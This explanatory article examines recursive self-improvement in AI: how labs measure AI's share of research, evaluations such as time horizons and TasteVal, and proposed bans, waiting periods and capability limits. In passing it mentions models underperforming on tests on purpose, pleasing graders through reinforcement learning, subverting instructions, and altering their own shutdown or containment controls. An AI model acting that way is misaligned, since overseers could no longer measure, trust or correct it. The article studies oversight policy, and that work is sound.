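In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly to mean AI systems building better ones, and argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines it more strictly, as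 a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company said that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

The effect of a ban depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. If the definition includes any AI contribution to a successor, the leading laboratories would already be in breach, whereas a company could always comply with a ban on fully autonomous improvement by keeping one engineer in the process. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. In practice, it is a company that uses one model, along with its staff and chips, to make the next.

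### From coding help to a closed loop

*递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, divides the range between these definitions into five levels. The table adds the decisions people still make at each level.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary assistance | Suggests and writes code | Nearly everything |
| 2. Optimising for a fixed goal | Rewrites, runs and measures code until a score improves | The goal and the score |
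| 3. Forming its own hypotheses | Proposes and designs experiments, alters model designs | The problem, and what counts as success |
| 4. Most of the research process | Carries work from idea to result | The general direction, and which results to trust |
| 5. Closed loop | Designs, trains and tests its successor | Nothing |

Anthropic runs a test of level two with each release. It gives its model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same results in less time. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

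In an example of level three, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in safety research, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

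When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said early versions had played an important part in the model's creation by helping staff monitor and debug the training run. In September, an OpenAI employee said in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people directed. Sam Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

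These accounts put the two companies at level three, with some work at level four. Nobody has publicly described a closed loop.

### Where to draw the line

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, set up a project with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000 to work out how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. It announced the project in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, takes up the same question in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* and also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The project's team sees broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

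Asking about configurations makes sense because one model can do very different jobs. It can suggest code when connected to a text editor. It can work through experiments all night if it has an allocation of chips, permission to start training runs and a score to improve. If it is also allowed to decide that the new model replaces the old one, it can carry out the whole cycle of self-improvement. A rule about configurations would therefore cover both the model's abilities and its permissions, which a laboratory sets and can show to an inspector.

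Huxiu's essay suggests four ways to interrupt the loop. A laboratory could restrict a system's permission to modify itself, control its access to chips and other key resources, separate the system that proposes a change from the one that evaluates it, and require human approval before any major change takes effect.

Human approval is the easiest of these to write into law and the easiest to reduce to a formality. An engineer who must approve 480 experiments in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to shorten the checks. An inspector could use the logs to see how often reviewers reject or change proposals, although a low rate might mean good proposals rather than careless review.

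### Why the last human share matters

A formula known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law shows how much a laboratory gains by handing over more of the work. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a project takes people 100 days and AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the human half still takes 50 days and the AI half takes 5. The project then takes 55 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work at the same speed, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast.

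| Share of work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

If people do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. The faster the AI, the more a laboratory gains by removing people. Dropping the last tenth of human work raises the pace from 5.3 to 10 times the original in the middle column, but from 9.2 to 100 times in the next one. A rule that keeps people in charge of a tenth of the work would therefore slow a laboratory little with slow AI and a great deal with fast AI. The pressure to break the rule would be strongest with fast AI, when the rule matters most.

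The fraction *f* refers to the work as it was before AI. Laboratories mostly publish the share of today's output that comes from AI, which can differ greatly from *f*.

### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much research and development AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. This was the figure that Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and others reported.

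Anthropic's models produced the ratings behind that estimate, grading work by how far AI had automated it. Models can grade far more work than people could read, but this means that a Claude model grades Claude, and that a new version of the grader could change the figure even if the work stayed the same. The estimate also depends heavily on what "led" means. It is unclear whether someone who sets a goal and reads the results days later has led the project or only commissioned it.

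The share of code written by AI is simpler to count. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, and the share was above 90% in September, according to the company's October securities filing. But the share cannot rise much further, and it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. If a team writes as much code by hand as it always did, and AI adds nine times as much in small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90% even though the original work is no faster.

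The volume of code has the same problem. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company said almost certainly overstated the real gain. According to the October filing, the multiple was over 45 in the third quarter. No other measure of Anthropic's progress rose that sharply over the summer.

Staff estimates are weaker evidence still. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says one straightforward reading of the claim is that AI is as useful as giving every employee four working hours for each real one, including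 for meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. Its staff had earlier guessed that engineers would get less than a twofold boost even with AI writing 90% of the code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and question framing, and cited its own research showing that people judge such speed-ups badly.

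### Time horizons

For its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model may need far less time than a person. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

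Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure using two existing collections of software and research tasks and 66 new short tasks. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

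The main limit of these measurements is their reliance on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the attempt, so laboratories have improved their models most on the kind of task that is also easiest for evaluators to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's update therefore included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

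Longer horizons also cost more to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the time needed for a test of the same quality will double at the same rate.

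### Choosing the next experiment

Research also requires deciding which experiment to run and what to conclude from it, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding, using eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Each run gets 40 hours of chip time. For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt.

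The multiplier measures how much chip time a model saves compared with an expert. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach the score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

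The final scores, regardless of chip time, show no such acceleration and doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but the quality of their best result has improved at the same pace as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 submissions that models had chosen as their official answers and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. They found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified one. The lack of new ideas may therefore be due as much to the short tasks on one chip as to a lack of ability in the models.

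TasteVal's tasks are tidier than real research because each has a clear, fast score and no one has to choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Anthropic has tried to get closer to testing the choice of what to work on, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview, shown only the work up to that point, proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Another Claude model judged the proposals, and the test included only cases where the researcher had chosen badly, so the improvement between models is more informative than the 64% figure itself.

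### Does compute limit the loop?

Experiments take time to run on chips, whether people or AI design them. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a project's time, and AI does the remaining 60% ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) insist in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress means much more than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

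Better taste eases the limit, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. If TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 held for real projects, the waiting would shrink from 0.4 to about 0.17, and the whole project would run 4.3 times as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a published forecasting model, its estimate of the chance that improving taste alone would sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that gains on one chip carry over to frontier research.

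Several bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Some improvements show their worth only at large scale, as the comparison of the Transformer with older networks suggested, so a laboratory cannot replace every big experiment with a small one. Anthropic also lists chip production, power grids and network bandwidth as possible constraints, although it thinks a stall unlikely. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that compute still sets the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement. METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and reported none that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the public cannot examine the best evidence.

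If AI experiments need ever more chips, an agency that counts chips and watches data centres can slow recursive self-improvement without knowing who designs the experiments. If they don't, a laboratory could keep accelerating with the hardware it already has, without any change visible in satellite images.

### METR inside Anthropic

All these measures track things that contribute to faster research. METR tried to measure the speed of research itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3.

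Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in the index, raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic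 optimises more for its internal benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, that is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They run one of the best-known forecasting models of AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect that by some point in 2027, AI researchers will be so good that a company would choose to keep them over the world's best human team working without AI.

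Claude leads an estimated 26% of the work, which alone could produce a speed-up of at most 1.35. The estimated speed-up of 1.7 is consistent with that share only if AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead. That is plausible given how Anthropic's engineers describe their days, and it would mean that a law tied to the "AI-led" share would miss a large part of the effect.

### The gauges as legal triggers

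Anthropic has already tried out a trigger on itself, a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Progress must run, or be expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research.

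In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in a confidential version, which METR read, that it might plausibly have passed the twofold threshold, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks it had already done so.

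A threshold of 2 falls well inside an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so analysts acting in good faith can put the same company on either side of it. In court, the company would argue for 1.4 and the regulator for 1.9.

| Gauge | Who measures it now | How a laboratory could game it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research AI leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Redefine "led"; have a person sign off | Only with internal records and a fixed definition |
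| Share of code AI writes | The laboratory | Change what counts as AI-written | Yes, with access to the codebase |
| Time horizon | METR | Withhold the best model; train it to do badly on the test | Yes for public models |
| Experiment choice (TasteVal) | Independent researchers | The same, or run the model with little time to think | Yes for public models, by those who hold the secret tasks |
| Overall speed of progress | Anthropic, and METR as a guest | Choose the benchmarks and the baseline years | Only from inside |

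Companies' incentives would also change once a law used one of these numbers. Salvaggio points out that METR's findings appeared less than two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, when a story of self-accelerating research might have appealed to investors. If the same finding forced Anthropic to stop training, the company would have a strong reason to produce a lower number.

Tests that outsiders can run on public models are the hardest to manipulate, but they miss the newest internal models, which laboratories use for their research. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule this out. An evaluator would need access during internal deployment and some way to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

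Other records might be harder to fake because companies already keep them for other reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Auditors already check spending, and a laboratory that replaced researchers with computing could not easily hide the change from them. But spending on chips also rises when a laboratory trains larger models, so a regulator could use capital's share of spending to decide where to investigate, not as proof of automation.

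For now, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls these releases patchy and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Even METR, which had unusual access, did not publish its doubts about the mid-July models until 5 November, nearly four months later and long enough for time horizons to double at the current rate.

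## Proposed bans and speed limits on recursive self-improvement

Since September 2026, politicians, campaigners and laboratory heads have proposed rules on recursive self-improvement, although no measure of it is yet good enough to settle a dispute in court. They disagree about what to forbid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban a kind of system, while Representative Ro Khanna would ban a kind of behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would make laboratories wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would limit how capable models may become. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The only one in use is a short version of Amodei's, which Anthropic applies to itself.

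### The bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the libertarian magazine Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

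The precursor clause matters more in practice than the ban on superintelligence. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors fear, prosecuting its maker afterwards would be little use, so the law has to apply earlier. Nuclear export controls restrict centrifuge parts as well as bombs for the same reason. But few factories need a uranium centrifuge, whereas customers may already be paying for the abilities that lead towards superintelligence. Reason objects that the list of precursors would cover AI systems people use today. If so, companies would have to withdraw current products or remove the listed traits from them.

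Reason reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could leave chatbots and coding tools on the market, but its effect would depend on how it defined self-improvement.

Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a ban on models that improve themselves recursively, and on models that alter their basic objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary. The agency would also license models, audit laboratories and regulate advanced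 chips.

Khanna's bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, and not on what AI executives wanted.

In Stan's summary, the words "on their own" clearly apply to a model that rewrites its objectives or shutdown controls. If they also apply to self-improvement, a laboratory could comply by keeping an engineer in the process. Otherwise, much of what Anthropic and OpenAI already do might need approval. Only the bill's text can settle this. Khanna had not introduced the bill when he described it to CNBC, and by early December there was still no news of an introduction or a published text.

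At the state level, a California senator introduced a package of bills on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Pressure from outside Congress

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has urged countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. On 28 September, Brakel (2026) endorsed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel also asked governments to pay for hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability in return for cooperation. Someone would have to decide when the safety research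 was good enough, a job Khanna would give to his agency.

Employees of AI companies have signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development, a word that now covers most proposals short of a halt. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to refusing to bolt a rocket engine to the back of the car. Another commenter sympathised but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed of development. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate.

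### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei took up the word in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that laboratories had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes a federal law with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them as follows, noting that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

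- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
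- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A laboratory would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Above set levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

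He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on laboratories to keep investors happy and stay competitive. During the 14 days, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei says the wait may get longer. He also says that current models cannot build their successors without people, but that models could do so in the near future.

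At the same time, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it pursues the goals its developers intend. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety work and that more than 100 others were following.

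These steps put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, since Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But he calls the steps experiments, no outsider can hold the company to them, and they do not bind its competitors. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

### How much time a wait would buy

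A waiting period does not stop research, because the laboratory can carry on with its previous model. Suppose the new model would let the laboratory work *r* times as fast as the old one does, and the laboratory must wait *w* days before using it. The next generation then arrives later by

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

If the new model doubles the pace, the old model does half as much work each day of the wait as the new one would, so a 60-day wait causes a 30-day delay. The table shows the delay per generation for other cases, assuming the old model could not finish the job during the wait.

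| Pace with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The delays add up over several generations. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the rule with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because the best AI already in use was only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might add a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months. The true figure is probably higher, since the longer wait in their simulation produced less delay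 for each day of waiting. All these numbers depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much each new AI speeds up research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. The Swedish mathematician had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

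A waiting period also slows feedback, an effect that the total delay doesn't measure. Under the rule, research can only use models that are at least *w* days old, so a breakthrough cannot feed back into the research that produced it within the same few weeks. Amodei calls this a "control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons in a reactor, but a closer comparison is with delayed neutrons. Under 1% of the neutrons in a uranium reactor emerge seconds after fission instead of instantly, and without this small lag the reaction could grow too fast for anyone to move the rods. A waiting period likewise gives people time to step in, but they still need the evidence and authority to do so.

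The rule also needs a clear starting point. Post-training has no natural end, so a laboratory could keep adjusting its model and argue that it had never finished a new one. It could also improve the model in steps each too small to count as "significantly more capable". If the laboratory sold access to a new model during the wait, it would have to stop customers, including rival laboratories, from using that model for the same research.

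### Capability limits and perplexity

Altman and Brockman made their proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only when developers have shown adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Agreement may be difficult, as Altman had described to employees three different pacing proposals from within the industry, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

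A limit on capability needs a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. To measure perplexity, an evaluator runs the model on text that was not in its training data and notes the probability, *p*, that it gave to each fragment that really came next. For *N* fragments,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

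The quantity in brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which pre-training is meant to reduce. If a model gives four successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki proposes measuring the perplexity of the base model, before post-training. He published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to see how far the company has got. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration. A more efficient training method can bring an equally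 capable model under a compute threshold, but a perplexity limit would still apply to it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

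The first of these objections arises because Pachocki measures the base model. That test cannot detect gains from post-training, such as those behind GPT-5, or from running a model for longer or in many copies.

A company trying to stay under the limit could easily game the test, because making a model look worse takes less skill than making it look better. The company could train mainly on code and mathematics, leaving the model bad at predicting novels and news but still excellent at AI research. It could also distort the model's output probabilities during the test, though an evaluator with full access could correct for that.

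Kaplan argues that capping the training stage that evaluators measure gives laboratories more reason to use reinforcement learning, which the evaluators don't measure. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader without doing what people wanted, so a safety rule that encouraged more of this training could make models less trustworthy.

Even honest laboratories would have to measure loss very precisely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that loss falls by only about 11% when compute rises tenfold. If that relationship still held, a 1% error in the loss would correspond to a difference of about 20% in compute. Laboratories also divide text into fragments of different lengths, so they would have to convert results to a common unit, such as loss per character. They would also have to test on the same secret text.

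Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. Models therefore passed the human level on this scale long ago, and the laboratories would need other tests to decide what dangers correspond to a given perplexity.

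### The proposals side by side

Several of these rules exist only as outlines, and public accounts leave some of their terms open.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who may allow exceptions | How long it lasts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits, and advanced development during a pause | Not reported | Permanent for superintelligence | Criminal, according to Reason |
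| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Khanna's bill | Models that self-improve or change their own objectives or controls | A new federal agency | Until guardrails exist and the agency approves | Criminal, for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |
| Türk's call | Unlimited use of recursive self-improvement | Not reported | Until research has made it safe | Pressure from governments |
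| Amodei's legal speed limit | Using a new frontier model to improve the next | Not reported | 60 to 90 days per model | Not reported |
| Anthropic's own wait | The same, except for safety and security work | Anthropic | 14 days per model | None |
| Altman–Brockman limits | Passing a capability limit without adequate safeguards | Not reported | Until the developer shows safeguards | Not reported |

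Four cases show how differently the main proposals would work in practice. The answers are based on summaries of the rules, so a final text could change them.

| Case | Sanders–Casar | Khanna | Amodei's speed limit | Altman–Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses a coding agent | Allowed only if the agent has no precursor trait | Probably allowed | Allowed with an older model; with a new one, only after the wait | Allowed below the limit |
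| Agents run approved experiments overnight | The same | Unclear | The same | Allowed below the limit |
| Agents design and train a successor unsupervised | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without the agency's approval | Allowed after the wait | Allowed until the successor would pass the limit |
| Agents do alignment research | Depends on the agent's traits | Unclear; the agency could approve it | Allowed at once, if the law copies Anthropic's exemption | Allowed below the limit |

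Under Amodei's rule, the engineer could use the new model on the first day to fix the payroll system but not to speed up a training program. An inspector would have to tell these uses apart in a company where one codebase may serve both. A laboratory could simplify the check by keeping new models off its research machines until the wait ended.

Experiments that AI agents run overnight are the hardest case for Khanna's bill, and the leading laboratories already do this kind of work. A person has chosen the goal and approved the plan, but the agents may run hundreds of trials before anyone looks at the results. Requiring human approval for each trial would remove most of the benefit, but if one approval could cover a whole night of trials, a company could use a single approval for a month of them.

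In the unsupervised case, Amodei's waiting period alone would permit a closed loop, provided each new model went unused for long enough before being added to the work. He relies on his other principles to stop a dangerous loop. Testers could block internal training, and a capability threshold could hold back a model without adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman's limit would also permit the loop, as long as the resulting models stayed below it. Khanna's bill would address the loop directly, whatever the model's capability.

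Alignment research is difficult to exempt because its results often also improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make models follow human intentions, but it also turned text predictors into products that people wanted to use. When Anthropic's Claude agents experimented with supervising a strong model with a weak one, they were looking for ways to improve the strong model's performance. If an exemption depended on the purpose of the research, a laboratory could truthfully describe much of its work as safety research. A stricter rule could exempt such research only if the laboratory kept the results out of its next model for a fixed time, but that would also delay the safety benefits.

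### The dispute over a ban

The argument for a ban is that AI development may speed up while human oversight does not. If the first generation of self-improving models takes six months to produce and each later one takes half as long as the last, the third takes six weeks. A review as long as the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic would then describe a model that the laboratory had already replaced. Reviewers could use AI to work faster, but they would have to trust systems like the ones under review. The argument requires only that runaway progress is possible and that nobody could undo the result.

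Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much this would speed up capabilities or how severe the risks would be. They recommend that the government set risk thresholds now and encourage any laboratory that crosses one to move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work and useful applications. Some critics doubt the motives of the companies that call for a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not take an earlier call from Anthropic as genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Amodei has since delayed a model and paused releases, which is some evidence against that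 view but does not prove that he would accept a much longer delay.

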